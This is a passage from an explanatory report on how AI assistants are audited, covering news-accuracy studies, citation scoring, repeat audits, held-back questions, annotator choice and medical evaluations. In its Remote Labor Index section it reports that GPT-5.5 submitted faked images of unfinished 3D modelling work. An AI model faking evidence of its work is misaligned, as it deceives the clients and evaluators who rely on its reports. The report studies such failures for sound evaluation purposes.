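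Publishers' own settings can also change the result. Many of the broadcasters normally block AI companies' crawlers, the programs that collect web pages, but lifted these blocks before and during the test. Owen (2025) reported for Nieman Lab that the BBC had done the same for its earlier study by changing its robots.txt, a file that specifies which parts of a website crawlers may visit. Lifting the blocks let the broadcasters see how assistants handle their journalism, but the assistants they tested had more access to it than their audiences' assistants normally have.

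Whether an AI product can access a publisher's pages can greatly affect which sources it cites. In February 2026, Grok 4 cited the BBC in 28.5% of its answers to questions drawn from BBC stories, GPT-5 in 0.2% and Claude 4.5 Sonnet in none. Suzgun and colleagues think the difference probably depends partly on how far each company respects publishers' restrictions. Claude still answered 90% of the questions correctly, using other sources. If the broadcasters had kept their blocks in place during testing, they might have found similar accuracy but quite different sourcing problems.

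### When a product doesn't answer

Products sometimes decline to answer a question, which researchers call abstention. NeevaAI abstained on 22.7% of Stanford's queries, while the other three products each abstained on fewer than 0.5%. NeevaAI put its answers on an ordinary page of search results, so it could leave one out and still give the user something to read, whereas a chatbot can offer only its reply.

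Annotators could rate NeevaAI only on the 1,120 or so queries it had answered, which complicates comparing it with products that attempted every query. If it had skipped the hardest queries, its scores would look too good. Liu and colleagues raised this possibility but did not find that it happened.

An invented example shows why one percentage isn't enough. Products A and B each get 100 questions. A declines 23 and gets 54 of the other 77 right. B answers all 100 and gets 60 right. A is more accurate when it answers (70% against 60%) and gives fewer wrong answers (23 against 40), but B gives more right answers. Which is better depends on how much harm a wrong answer does, so auditors should publish the number of right, wrong and missing answers for each product.

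By 2025, AI assistants had almost stopped refusing to answer news questions. The broadcasters recorded 17 refusals in 3,113 questions, or 0.5%, compared with 3% in the BBC's earlier study. The EBU also cites NewsGuard's regular audits of chatbots, in which the share of prompts without an answer fell from 31% in August 2024 to 0% in August 2025. NewsGuard linked the change to chatbots' adoption of live web search.

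Over the same year, the share of prompts that led a chatbot to repeat a false claim rose from 18% to 35%, and NewsGuard titled its report *AI False Information Rate Nearly Doubles in One Year*. The headline is correct, but much of the increase came from chatbots no longer leaving prompts unanswered. In August 2024, they answered only 69% of the prompts, and 26% of those answers repeated a false claim. A year later, they answered every prompt, and 35% of the answers repeated a false claim. The share of prompts that led to a correct debunking also rose, from 51% to 65%.

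### How quickly results go out of date

A model can change considerably within weeks while keeping its name. Shortly after GPT-5's launch in August 2025, the SpiralBench benchmark tested the API model "gpt-5-chat-latest" on conversations about delusions and conspiracies, and recorded roughly ten times as much harmful behaviour as helpful behaviour. In early October, Kirgis and colleagues ran the same 14 opening prompts on the model of the same name and found a similar imbalance in favour of helpful behaviour.

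An unannounced update to GPT-5 is a more likely explanation than a difference in set-up between the two runs, because GPT-4o's results stayed about the same. A model name that ends in "latest" refers to whatever version the company currently offers. Some API models instead have a date in their name, such as "gpt-5.4-2026-03-05", which marks a particular version. The company can still change the search tool or the safety filters around a dated model.

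Whole products change too. NeevaAI closed to the public a few months after the Stanford test. The broadcasters left Google's AI Overviews out of their 2025 audit because they often didn't appear for questions about current news, but in NPR's August 2026 test they appeared for nearly every question.

Audits have no standard expiry date. An audit's description of how products fail may stay useful longer than its percentages. For instance, the broadcasters found in 2025 that assistants presented out-of-date facts as current, such as naming Francis as Pope after his death. Full Fact found the same type of error in newer products in 2026, so it is still worth testing for.

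### The BBC's two rounds

Auditors can repeat a test to find out whether a product has improved. The BBC was the only broadcaster in the 2025 audit that had done an earlier round. Its journalists found significant issues in 51% of 362 answers from December 2024 and in 37% of 237 answers from May and June 2025.

| Significant issues | First round | Second round | Drop in points | Margin of error in points |
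|---|---|---|---|---|
| Of any kind | 51% | 37% | 14 | 8 |
| Accuracy | 31% | 25% | 6 | 7 |
| Missing context | 22% | 13% | 9 | 6 |
| Opinion presented as fact | 12% | 3% | 9 | 4 |

The margins are standard 95% margins, calculated as if every answer were independent. For the top row, the margin is 1.96 × √(0.51 × 0.49 ÷ 362 + 0.37 × 0.63 ÷ 237) = 0.08, or 8 points, so the overall drop could plausibly be anywhere between 6 and 22 points.

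Four assistants answered the same questions, so the answers were not independent and the true margin of error is wider. But the variance would have to triple before the margin reached 14 points, so chance is unlikely to explain the overall drop. The smaller drop in accuracy problems could easily be due to chance.

However, the BBC also changed the versions it tested and the mix of questions between the rounds. It first tested paid versions of ChatGPT, Copilot and Perplexity, and the standard version of Gemini. In the second round it used free versions of all four. If the paid versions were better, this switch would have hidden some of the improvement. The change in questions probably made the improvement look larger, because fewer of them concerned developing stories, which are hard for assistants. The published results don't show which effect was larger.

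The results for individual assistants slightly support the idea that newer models caused much of the progress. Gemini's share of answers with significant accuracy problems fell from 46% to 25%, the biggest improvement of the four, and the BBC had not moved it from a paid version to a free one. ChatGPT ran on GPT-4o in both rounds, and its accuracy did not improve. But each assistant gave only about 90 answers in the first round and 60 in the second, so the margin of error on Gemini's 21-point drop is about 15 points.

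Some of the other changes are too large for the choice of questions to explain. The number of answers without a direct link to any source fell from 25 to one, and most of the 25 had come from Gemini. But Gemini's overall rate of significant sourcing problems stayed at about 47%.

The BBC therefore has good evidence that its journalists found fewer serious problems in the second round and reasonable evidence that Gemini became more accurate, but no evidence that the products improved by 14 points. To measure that, it would have needed to test each product on the same tier, paid or free, in both rounds with equally difficult questions, or at least test the paid and free versions side by side.

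### Gender Shades and its follow-up

The best-known repeat audit examined face analysis products. For *Gender Shades* (2018), Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru tested products from Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese service Face++ that guess a person's gender from a photograph. They used portraits of 1,270 members of parliament from three African and three European countries. No product got more than 0.8% of the lighter-skinned men wrong, but error rates for darker-skinned women reached 34.7%. The researchers named the companies when they published the results.

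In August 2018, Inioluwa Deborah Raji and Buolamwini ran the same photographs through the three products again. They also tested Amazon and Kairos, which the first audit had not covered. *Actionable Auditing* (2019) reported the results.

| Company | In the first audit? | Error on darker-skinned women, 2017 | Error on darker-skinned women, August 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Face++ | Yes | 34.5% | 4.1% |
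| IBM | Yes | 34.7% | 17.0% |
| Microsoft | Yes | 20.8% | 1.5% |
| Amazon | No | not tested | 31.4% |
| Kairos | No | not tested | 22.5% |

All three companies named in the first audit had improved, and the other two, Amazon and Kairos, did worse than any of them. This is consistent with the idea that naming companies makes them fix their products, but it is not the proof people often take it for. Nobody had tested Amazon and Kairos in 2017, so they might have improved just as much from a worse start. Five companies is also a very small sample.

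NewsGuard at first published only a combined result for all the chatbots it tested, arguing that singling out a "worst offender" would distract from flaws they all shared. This may be fairer to the lowest-scoring company, but it gives each company less reason to worry about its own score.

### Held-back questions

The follow-up to *Gender Shades* reused the original photographs, which made the two rounds comparable. But reusing them left open whether the products had become better at recognising darker-skinned women in general or only the women in those photographs.

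Audits of chatbots have the same problem. Once the questions are public, a company can correct its product's answers to them without fixing whatever caused the errors, which wouldn't help a user who asked about something else. The company could write a rule that returns a prepared reply to a known question, add the right answers to a model's training data, or direct the search tool to a good page for the question's exact wording.

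The same thing can happen unintentionally. Journalists write about the audit, fact-checkers publish corrections, and a chatbot with web search finds their work. NewsGuard says the growing number of such corrections is one reason its tests produce different answers when repeated later.

Auditors can detect this by dividing their questions at random into two halves and publishing only one. Because the division is random, both halves should be about equally hard. The auditors test the product on both halves, then do so again in the next round.

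Suppose a product fails 40% of both the published and the held-back questions in the first round. If it later fails 15% of both, it has probably improved in general. If it fails 10% of the published questions and 38% of the held-back ones, the improvement is mostly limited to the published questions, either because somebody fixed those answers or because of the publicity. With 150 questions in each half, the margin of error on that 28-point difference is about 9 points. With only 15 in each half, as in a set the size of the broadcasters' 30 questions, the margin would be about 29 points, too wide to detect even a difference this large.

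The company could find the held-back questions in its records, because the auditor has to send them to the company's servers in the first round. This is especially likely if the company has worked out which account is the auditor's. A stricter design adds a third group of questions that nobody sends until the second round. This group has no first-round result, but because the questions were divided at random, the other groups' first-round result is a fair estimate of what it would have been.

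NewsGuard relies on new questions instead, which companies can't easily prepare for. It tests chatbots on false claims in the month when the claims are spreading, and it has given fresh claims and prompts to researchers who asked to check its findings. But a change in results from one month to the next may come from the claims rather than the chatbots.

This makes it hard to extend NewsGuard's series to late 2026. Chatbots failed 7% of the time in its August 2026 test with NPR, compared with 35% in its audit a year earlier. But the NPR test covered only state propaganda, while the earlier audit covered more chatbots and a broader mix of false claims. The claims in the NPR test were also all newer, so the two tests had none in common. Asking a few held-back questions in both tests would have given some idea of how much of the difference came from better chatbots.

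## What annotators are asked to judge

Auditors need to tell annotators what counts as a fault and whether to judge a whole answer, one sentence, one citation or a finished piece of work. The same answer can do well by one of these measures and badly by another.

In the EBU's audit, the Dutch broadcaster NOS asked Copilot who the pope was. Copilot named Francis as the current pope, then added that he had died on 21 April 2025, and cited the same Wikipedia page for both claims. An annotator rating each sentence for accuracy would mark the first wrong and the second right. One rating the whole answer would fail it and would also notice that it contradicts itself. One rating citations would check only whether the Wikipedia page supported the two claims.

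Ratings of whole answers can reflect contradictions, tone and missing facts, but a long answer has more chances to fail than a short one. Sentence ratings show how much of an answer is sound, but annotators have no sentence to mark down when a fact is missing. Citation ratings show which links a reader can rely on, provided the annotators count all the links. When the Belgian broadcaster VRT asked about the "Gulf of America", Perplexity listed nine VRT pages but referred to only three in its text. An auditor who counted only the links attached to sentences would have missed the other six, which included articles on first-class train seats and a mumps outbreak.

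For work such as an animation or a floor plan, annotators can judge whether a client would accept the finished product, because they can't usefully divide such work into sentences.

### Stanford's three steps

Liu and colleagues had their annotators rate whole answers, then sentences, then citations. In the first step, annotators saw the question and the answer with its citations hidden, so that many links couldn't make the answer look well researched. Before checking the answer, they rated on a five-point scale how far they agreed that it was "fluent and cohesive" and that it was "helpful and informative".

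In the second step, annotators removed sentences that needed no source, such as a product's remarks about itself or its questions to the user. There were few of these, because the researchers wanted a source for every statement about the outside world, even "The Pope is Catholic". The researchers argued that a fact may be obvious to one reader and not to another, and that AI products can get obvious things wrong.

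This rule is strict, and an answer with a link after every plain fact would be tiresome to read. Liu and colleagues accept that a company might not want to display every citation, and they leave that decision to its designers. But outside auditors can count only visible links, so a product that did not display some of its sources would have scored worse.

In the third step, annotators judged whether each page cited by a sentence gave it full, partial or no support. The test was whether an ordinary reader would agree with the sentence if it began "According to this page". For sentences with several citations, annotators also judged whether the pages together fully supported the sentence.

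### Citation recall, precision and F1

The researchers calculated three scores from these judgements:

- Citation recall = sentences with full support from their citations ÷ sentences that need a source
- Citation precision = (citations that give full support + partial citations that count) ÷ all citations
- F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

A citation that supports just part of a sentence counts only if the sentence's citations together support all of it and no single one does so alone. Liu and colleagues give the example of a sentence saying that cycling improves cardiovascular health and lowers cholesterol. One cited page covers only cardiovascular health and the other only cholesterol. Together they support the whole sentence, so both citations count, and recall and precision are both 100%.

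Under this rule, if the product added a citation to a third page that covered both benefits, the two partial citations would no longer count. Precision would fall from 2/2 to 1/3, even though the reader would gain a better source and still have the other two.

The paper also works through an outline of an answer with three sentences and eight citations:

| Sentence | Full support | Partial support | No support |
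|---|---|---|---|
| First | page 1 | page 3 | page 2 |
| Second | page 1 | none | pages 2 and 4 |
| Third | page 4 | page 5 | none |

Every sentence has a page that fully supports it, so recall is 3/3, or 100%. Only three of the eight citations count, so precision is 3/8, or 37.5%. The two partial citations don't count because another page already supports the whole sentence.

F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, which stays closer to the lower score than an ordinary average does. For this answer, F1 is 2 × 0.375 × 1 ÷ 1.375, or about 55%, while the ordinary average would be 69%. The difference matters if a product attaches dozens of pages to every sentence to raise the chance that one of them fits. With 100% recall and 5% precision, its ordinary average would be 52.5%, but its F1 would be under 10%.

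However, F1 would also be 55% for an answer with 37.5% recall and 100% precision. Readers can't check most of that answer, whereas they can check all of the first one after opening some useless links. Auditors who publish F1 should therefore publish recall and precision too.

### Support and truth

A cited source can support a sentence that is false. When the BBC asked about bird flu, Copilot replied that a vaccine trial was under way in Oxford and cited a BBC article from 2006. An annotator who only compared the sentence with the article could reasonably have marked it as fully supported, although the news was almost 20 years old.

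Liu and colleagues chose to measure support because the truth of all but the simplest claims is hard to establish. An annotator needs only the sentence and the cited page to judge support, and can rate an answer about telescopes without knowing any astronomy. Readers can then look at the source and decide whether to trust it.

The broadcasters asked their journalists to judge both whether answers were true and whether the cited sources supported them, which took far more work. When the Swiss broadcaster SRF asked ChatGPT what China exports, the answer was full of figures, many of which were in neither of the cited sources. SRF's journalist found it nearly impossible to establish whether they were true.

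### The broadcasters' five criteria

The journalists rated each whole answer on five criteria. They rated facts and direct quotes separately, but the EBU counts both under accuracy.

| Criterion | What journalists judged | Example of a problem | Answers with significant issues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | Are the facts and direct quotes correct? | Perplexity said Czech law bans surrogacy, which it neither bans nor permits | 20% |
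| Sourcing | Do the sources support the claims? | ChatGPT, Copilot and Gemini all made up links to pages that did not exist | 31% |
| Opinion and fact | Can a reader tell them apart? | Copilot stated a Czech politician's praise of NATO as fact | 6% |
| Editorialisation | Does the answer add a view in the broadcaster's name? | ChatGPT cited the Belgian broadcaster RTBF for the word "simplistic", which RTBF had not used | 6% of answers that used the broadcaster's content |
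| Context | Does a non-expert get enough information to understand the answer? | Copilot reported only one side of a radio debate about Chinese exports | 14% |

Context is the hardest of these to judge one sentence at a time. VRT received an answer from ChatGPT stating that climate change had intensified 25 of the 219 extreme weather events analysed in 2024, or 11%. Both numbers came from the source, but the answer was misleading because scientists had enough information to investigate only 29 of the 219 recorded events. Climate change had intensified 25 of those 29, or 86%.

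For each criterion, journalists chose "no issues", "some issues", "significant issues" or "don't know". An accuracy error was rated "significant" rather than "some" if it could materially mislead the reader, and the other criteria followed the same principle. The word "could" makes this a fairly low bar, since an error that would mislead only some readers still qualifies.

Small errors can be significant. In an answer ChatGPT gave the BBC, the police reopened a murder investigation after a wrongly convicted man was cleared. They had actually reopened it while his appeal was still under way. The BBC's journalist called the answer "materially inaccurate and materially unfair to Merseyside Police" because it made the police look slow to act. An outsider might have considered the error a minor slip about timing.

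The severity threshold strongly affects the headline figure. If the EBU had counted every issue rather than only the significant ones, its figure would have been 81% instead of 45%.

### How the criteria set the ranking

The choice of criteria also affects which product looks worst. The EBU's counts give these shares of answers with significant issues:

| | ChatGPT | Copilot | Gemini | Perplexity |
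|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facts | 20% | 18% | 14% | 16% |
| Direct quotes, where an answer had any | 11% | 4% | 20% | 11% |
| Sourcing | 24% | 15% | 72% | 15% |
| Opinion presented as fact | 8% | 6% | 6% | 6% |
| Editorialisation, where an answer used the broadcaster's content | 4% | 3% | 11% | 7% |
| Context | 10% | 23% | 13% | 10% |
| Any of these | 36% | 37% | 76% | 30% |

ChatGPT did worst on facts, Copilot on context, and Gemini on sourcing and quotes. With facts and quotes combined, each of the four assistants had significant accuracy problems in 18% to 22% of answers, so an audit of accuracy alone would have found little difference between them.

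Gemini came last overall mainly because of sourcing. An EBU rule contributed to this by counting any answer without a direct link to a source as having a significant sourcing issue, even if everything in it was true. When NOS asked whether Turkey was in the EU, Gemini replied that the fact was too widely known to need a link to NOS's reporting. Stanford's annotators would also have wanted a source. But a correct answer without a link doesn't mislead the reader, so this rule is stricter than the one for accuracy.

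Copilot probably did poorly on context because its answers were short. The Swedish broadcaster SVT pointed out that they were the shortest of the four, which left little room to explain a complicated story. Someone who wanted a quick answer might have preferred them.

### Questions with one right answer

Auditors can avoid many of these judgements by asking questions that have one checkable answer. The Tow Center, a journalism research centre at Columbia University, did this with eight AI search tools in February 2025. *AI Search Has a Citation Problem*, in the Columbia Journalism Review, reports the results.

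The researchers chose ten articles from each of 20 publishers. They used only excerpts that brought up the original article in the first three results of an ordinary Google search. They gave each tool an excerpt and asked for the article's headline, publisher, date and web address, for a total of 1,600 queries. They then checked whether the tool had found the right article, publisher and address.

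Each answer received one of six labels: correct, correct but incomplete, partially incorrect, completely incorrect, not provided, or a label for publishers that blocked the tool's crawler. Together, the tools answered more than 60% of the queries incorrectly, with rates from 37% for Perplexity to 94% for Grok 3. ChatGPT misidentified 134 of its 200 articles, expressed doubt only 15 times and never declined to answer. Copilot declined more often than it answered, and a pass-or-fail label would not have separated its refusals from ChatGPT's wrong answers.

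This type of test is easy to repeat and leaves annotators little to disagree about, but it still requires some judgement. Some tools linked to a copy of the article on Yahoo News or AOL, which is good enough for most readers but of little use to the publisher, so auditors need a rule for these cases. Answers can also be partly right. Grok 3 sometimes named the right article but made up its URL, so its 94% error rate may include such answers.

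CJR acknowledges that few people use chatbots in this way. The results are good evidence of how well these tools could trace a quotation in early 2025, but not of whether they could give a fair account of a trade war, a task with no answer key.

### Voting between two answers

In preference voting, people compare two answers to the same question and choose the better one. The best-known example is Chatbot Arena, a website where users put a question to two unnamed models and vote on the replies. A statistical model turns the votes into ratings, often called Elo scores after the system used in chess. On the usual scale, the chance that a model rated A beats a model rated B is 1 ÷ (1 + 10^((B − A) ÷ 400)), so a lead of 400 points means odds of ten to one.

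Voters don't need a rubric and can notice qualities that nobody thought to put in one. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* gives both types of score for AA-Briefcase, a test of office work. Claude Opus 5.5 and Google's Gemini 4 Carbon were almost level on the rubric, at 61.2% and 61.8%. But Opus had an Elo score of 1800 to Gemini's 1611, which implies that Opus would win about three in four comparisons with Gemini. Opus had the highest Elo score of the five models listed, although it came fourth on the rubric.

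The drawback of voting is that the winning answer may still be wrong. In the broadcasters' audit, ChatGPT, Gemini and Copilot all made the same mistake about the Pope. A voter choosing between any two of their answers could only have picked the better-presented mistake or called it a tie. Voters may also reward answers that merely look good. The Stanford annotators tended to find answers more useful when the citations were worse, and most people who vote on a chatbot's reply probably don't open its links.

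### Comparison with a professional's work

Annotators can also compare an AI product's work with a person's. *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) did this for 240 freelance projects, including architectural plans, animations and data analysis. Half of the projects had taken a professional more than 11.5 hours. The researchers came mainly from the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, and the data company Scale AI.

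An evaluator reads the client's brief, looks at the professional's work and then examines the AI's. There are three possible ratings:

1. A reasonable client would not accept the AI's work.
2. A reasonable client would accept it, and it meets the brief as well as the professional's.
3. It also exceeds the professional's work in overall quality.

Three evaluators judge each project independently, and the majority decides. Each evaluator must give written reasons. If the professional left out something minor, evaluators must not penalise the AI for the same omission. The automation rate is the share of projects rated 2 or 3.

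Mazeika and colleagues first tried a detailed rubric for each project. They found that AI work could meet the listed requirements and still fall short of professional standards, especially in design. The question "Would a reasonable client accept this?" is vaguer but much closer to what a buyer wants to know.

A pass-or-fail rating doesn't show how close failed work came to being acceptable. An eight-second video in place of an eight-minute one fails, and so does a web game that works but has poor graphics. The researchers therefore also had evaluators compare pairs of AI agents and decide whose work was closer to being acceptable. Evaluators compared overall quality only if both agents had succeeded. On this measure, ChatGPT agent ranked above Claude Sonnet 4.5, even though clients would have accepted fewer of its projects (1.3% against 2.1%).

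Epoch AI, a research group, instead gave partial credit when it tested models on its own staff's regular tasks. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra led with an average of 65% on the group's rubric, while they scored 17.9% and 20.8% on the Remote Labor Index. The tasks were different, so the scoring method can't account for the whole gap. But a model that meets two-thirds of the requirements may still finish few jobs to a usable standard. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) found that none of six models met the standard Epoch expects of an employee.

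Evaluators on the Remote Labor Index have to open the submitted files, which is sometimes the only way to catch a fault. 新智元's *AI打工大排行* (2026), an article from a Chinese technology outlet, describes a 3D modelling project for which GPT-5.5 submitted faked images of its work. Only someone who opened the 3D model could see the deception. The same article reports that automated graders tried by the Center for AI Safety overstated GPT-5.5's score almost threefold, though they ranked the models in roughly the right order.

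The best agent scored 2.5% on the index in October 2025, and in November 2026 Anthropic listed Claude Fable 5.2 at 41.3%. Human evaluators judge every piece of work on the index, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. Anthropic's product page does not name the people who judged Fable 5.2's work, but the index's makers were probably involved, because they keep 230 of the 240 projects private.

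### Hiding product names

Annotators may have opinions about the companies whose products they rate. For example, CBC/Radio-Canada was suing OpenAI when it took part in the broadcasters' audit. The organisers removed the assistants' names before the journalists rated the answers, so that nobody could knowingly mark ChatGPT more harshly.

However, the style of an answer can reveal which product wrote it. The broadcasters noticed that Copilot's answers were short, while Perplexity's had long lists of sources, including 19 links in one answer about the Myanmar earthquake. The only link in one Copilot answer led to a search page on Bing, which Microsoft owns along with Copilot.

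Gemini was the easiest to recognise because 54% of its answers made wrong or uncheckable claims about sources, against at most 4% for any other assistant. A journalist who saw equal numbers of answers from all four and guessed "Gemini" whenever such a claim appeared would be right at least 82% of the time (54 out of 66 guesses).

Auditors can't remove all of these clues, because the links and the length are part of what annotators have to judge. They can delay some, as Liu and colleagues did by hiding citations in the first step. They can also ask annotators to guess the product after each rating. With four products, guesses that are right about a quarter of the time would suggest that hiding the names had worked. A higher rate would show that bias was possible, but not that it had affected the ratings.

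Evaluators on the Remote Labor Index know which work is the professional's, because they use it as the standard. An evaluator who distrusts AI could therefore reject work that a client would have accepted. Two of the researchers re-examined AI work from 50 random projects and found no wrongful rejections, but with a sample that small, the true rate could still have been as high as 5.8%, more than twice the best agent's score at the time. The two researchers could also have shared the evaluators' bias. A stricter check would show new evaluators both pieces of work without saying which was the AI's.

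## Who the annotators are

Two people can apply the same rubric to the same answer and find different faults in it, because they know different things or disagree about what a good answer is. Auditors mostly use five kinds of annotator.

| Annotators | What they notice | Cost | How they can mislead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paid crowd workers | Whether a cited page supports a sentence | About $12 to $15 an hour | They may rush, lack background knowledge or have a chatbot do the work |
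| People from the affected trade, such as journalists | Missing context and misuse of their own work | Staff time | They have a stake in the result |
| Doctors, lawyers and other qualified experts | Advice that sounds sensible but is dangerous | Well over $100 an hour for doctors | An audit can afford only a few, so each one's opinions count for a lot |
| Members of the groups concerned | Whether an answer would insult or fail someone like them | Depends on how hard they are to find | A handful of people may not be typical of the group |
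| The researchers themselves | Breaches of a rubric they know well | Their own time | They know what result they expect |

### Stanford's crowd and the broadcasters' journalists

Liu and colleagues hired 34 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk (MTurk), a website where people do small tasks for pay. Applicants earned $6.50 for a test in which they read the guidelines and judged five answers. Those who did well then received $1.00 for each answer with citations and $0.38 for each answer without. The second rate was lower because there were no cited pages to open. At about four minutes an answer, $1.00 works out at $15 an hour, the researchers' target. For comparison, *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (2025), a study of AI-assisted annotation, gives $12 an hour as the rate recommended by Prolific, a rival platform.

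The four search engines produced roughly 5,500 answers, and rating each answer once took about 365 hours and cost at most $5,500 in wages. Crowd workers suit this task because checking a citation takes no special knowledge, which makes carelessness a bigger risk than ignorance. *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?* (2026) cites research from 2008 in which the pooled judgements of non-experts matched those of experts on a range of language tasks. However, pooling requires several ratings of each item, and most answers in the Stanford study got only one.

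In the EBU's audit, 271 journalists rated 3,062 answers, including those to local questions, which is about 11 each. Stanford's workers averaged about 175. One unusually harsh journalist could therefore hardly change the headline figure of 45%, while one careless Stanford worker could have spoiled about 3% of the ratings. But a journalist who rates 11 answers gets little practice with the rubric.

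The journalists rarely felt unable to judge. Of the 2,709 core answers, they chose "don't know" for accuracy in 41 and for context in 27. They chose it most often, 123 times, when judging whether an answer had presented opinion as fact. Crowd workers might not have chosen "don't know" any more often, because people who haven't followed a story can't tell when an answer has left out much of it.

### Doctors who check an automated grader

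Annotators' lack of knowledge matters most when the answers concern health. *The risks of AI-generated health advice* (2026), an editorial in a medical journal, describes a test in which chatbots left out emergency precautions about miscarriage and recommended water for infants. A layperson could easily see nothing wrong with the advice about water.

Doctors are expensive, so some auditors use them only to check a cheaper automated grader. For *A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior*, Weilnhammer, Hou and colleagues (2026) had a language model play 30 types of vulnerable user, such as someone with mania who wants permission to do something risky. It held 810 conversations with nine models from five companies, through the API rather than the public apps, and an automated grader scored every conversation. Claude Sonnet 4.5 showed the least concerning behaviour and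 Grok 4 the most. Newer models generally did better than older ones from the same company, except at xAI, which makes Grok.

The researchers then recruited 27 licensed doctors through Prolific to rate 375 of the 6,329 exchanges. Each session paid $65 and took a median of 22 minutes, which is about $177 an hour, twelve times what Stanford's workers earned. The 488 ratings cost about $4 each. At that price, getting one doctor's rating for every exchange would have cost around $26,000.

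Of the ten doctors who gave a specialty, six were family doctors, three were non-specialists and one was an anaesthetist. None of them was a mental-health specialist, though the words "clinically validated" in the title might suggest otherwise. Family doctors see plenty of depression, but the models behaved worst with simulated users who had psychosis or mania, where a psychiatrist's opinion would have been more valuable. The doctors also saw each exchange without the rest of the conversation, so their ratings can't confirm one of the audit's main findings, that harm builds up over many turns.

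Weilnhammer, a psychiatrist, scored 270 complete conversations and largely agreed with the grader, but had also helped to write the simulated users. The 27 doctors had not helped with the design. Their ratings matched the grader's somewhat better than they matched one another's (a correlation of 0.49 against 0.41, where 1 would be perfect). Weilnhammer and colleagues conclude that the grader is at least as reliable as an independent clinical judgement. That seems fair, but it is a weak standard because two doctors often disagree about the same exchange.

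### Doctors who write the answer key

Doctors can also decide in advance what a product should say. In January 2026 OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, which advises people on symptoms and on how soon to see a doctor. Within days, Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues tested it on its public website (*ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*, 2026). They described 60 patients and wrote 16 versions of each description, changing details such as the patient's race or adding a friend's reassurance. Three doctors on the team set the right level of urgency for each case, from staying at home to going to the emergency department. ChatGPT Health had to choose one of four letters, so the researchers could score its 960 answers without human raters.

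ChatGPT Health advised seeing a doctor within 24 to 48 hours instead of going to the emergency department in 33 of 64 answers (52%) about clear emergencies. Those answers covered only two conditions. It made this error in 28 of 32 answers about a severe asthma attack and in 5 of 32 about diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous complication of diabetes. In an extra test of four textbook emergencies, including stroke, it made no such error in 128 answers.

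Most of the headline figure therefore depends on the three doctors' view of one asthma attack. If they had accepted a visit within 48 hours as an alternative, the case would no longer have counted as a clear emergency, and the rate would have been 16%. They had good reason to be strict, because the patient had used a rescue inhaler four times without relief, and the doctors worked from published guidelines and agreed closely with one another.

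Other doctors might still set the levels differently. In *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*, Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026) gave the same 60 cases to six other models. A doctor on their team reviewed 15 disputed answers and chose a level within the original team's acceptable range for only six. Because these answers were disputed, the doctor would probably have agreed with much more of the full answer key.

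Fraile Navarro and colleagues also found a gap in the scale, which had no option between going to the emergency department now and seeing a doctor within 24 to 48 hours. When the models answered the emergency cases in their own words, graders marked half of the answers as not urgent enough, but all of those answers recommended same-day care. The team didn't test ChatGPT Health, so this finding doesn't overturn the 52%, but it makes that figure harder to interpret.

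Another of Ramaswamy's findings needed no medical judgement to score, because it only required counting how often ChatGPT Health showed a banner with a link to a suicide helpline. For a patient who had thought about taking a lot of pills, the banner appeared in all 16 answers when the message described only symptoms and history, but in none when the message also included normal blood tests. It does take a doctor to see that normal blood tests don't make such a patient safer.

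### Doctors who rate every answer

For *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models* (2026), Xiao, Liao and colleagues put 150 questions about breathing problems to the public versions of ChatGPT, Gemini and Grok in July 2026, asking each question twice. Two respiratory physicians rated all 900 answers without knowing which product had produced them, and a third settled disagreements.

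| | ChatGPT-5.5 | Gemini 3.5 Flash | Grok 4.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clinically acceptable | 88.0% | 81.3% | 74.0% |
| Major safety error | 3.3% | 6.0% | 10.0% |
| Not urgent enough, high-risk questions only | 8.0% | 16.0% | 22.0% |

These figures are for the first round of answers. A third of the questions were about high-risk emergencies, a far larger share than in ordinary use, so the totals aren't everyday error rates.

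A panel of five clinicians wrote a standard for each question and removed any question they couldn't agree on. This made the ratings fairer, since no product lost marks over a point that doctors dispute. But patients ask about disputed points too, and the audit has no results for those.

### Three psychiatrists and one rubric

*Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (Jafari, Rust and colleagues, 2026) kept the disputed cases in. Three psychiatrists rated 360 answers that GPT-5, Claude 4 Sonnet, Grok 4 and Llama 3.2 gave to invented messages about mental health. They scored eight factors from 1 to 5, using the same rubric, after practising with it together for 90 minutes. Reliability on the eight factors ranged from 0.09 to 0.30 on the study's main measure, where 1 is perfect and anything below 0.40 counts as poor.

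The widest disagreement was over "boundaries and ethical disclaimers", meaning how clearly an answer set out the chatbot's limits. Psychiatrist C gave 332 of the 360 answers a 2, while Psychiatrist A used only 3, 4 and 5. A gave 170 answers a 4, and C gave 163 of those a 2. With a pass mark of 3, A would have passed every answer and C would have failed at least 92%.

Interviews afterwards explained the gap. C gave high marks only to answers that reminded the user they were talking to an AI and not a professional, while A was satisfied if the answer didn't claim to be therapy and suggested professional help.

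The psychiatrists also had different general priorities. A asked first whether an answer could hurt someone. B worried about answers "so cold or generic that the person closes the chat" and doesn't try again. C thought an answer might suit one cultural community and be completely wrong for another. They disagreed most about answers that might reinforce hallucinations or support suicidal thoughts, and least about answers about ADHD.

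Jafari and colleagues' claim that C saw the most potential for harm is doubtful. They make it because C gave the highest scores on the two harm factors, but they also describe 5 as the best score on every factor, which would mean that C saw the least.

The researchers argue that better measurement can't resolve these differences, because they come from clinical philosophies that are each reasonable. This is convincing for B's concern about cold answers, but less so for disclaimers. An auditor could replace the disclaimer factor with two factual questions: whether the answer said it came from an AI, and whether it suggested professional help. A and C would probably have agreed on both. They would still have disagreed about whether disclaimers matter, but the auditor could publish how often they appeared and let readers decide.

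Three psychiatrists are too few to show how common each view is in the profession, but their disagreement shows that an audit with only one psychiatrist could have reached almost any conclusion about disclaimers.

### Crowd workers who use chatbots

Workers paid for their own judgement may submit a chatbot's instead. This is a particular problem in an audit of AI products, because a worker might ask ChatGPT to judge an answer that ChatGPT wrote.

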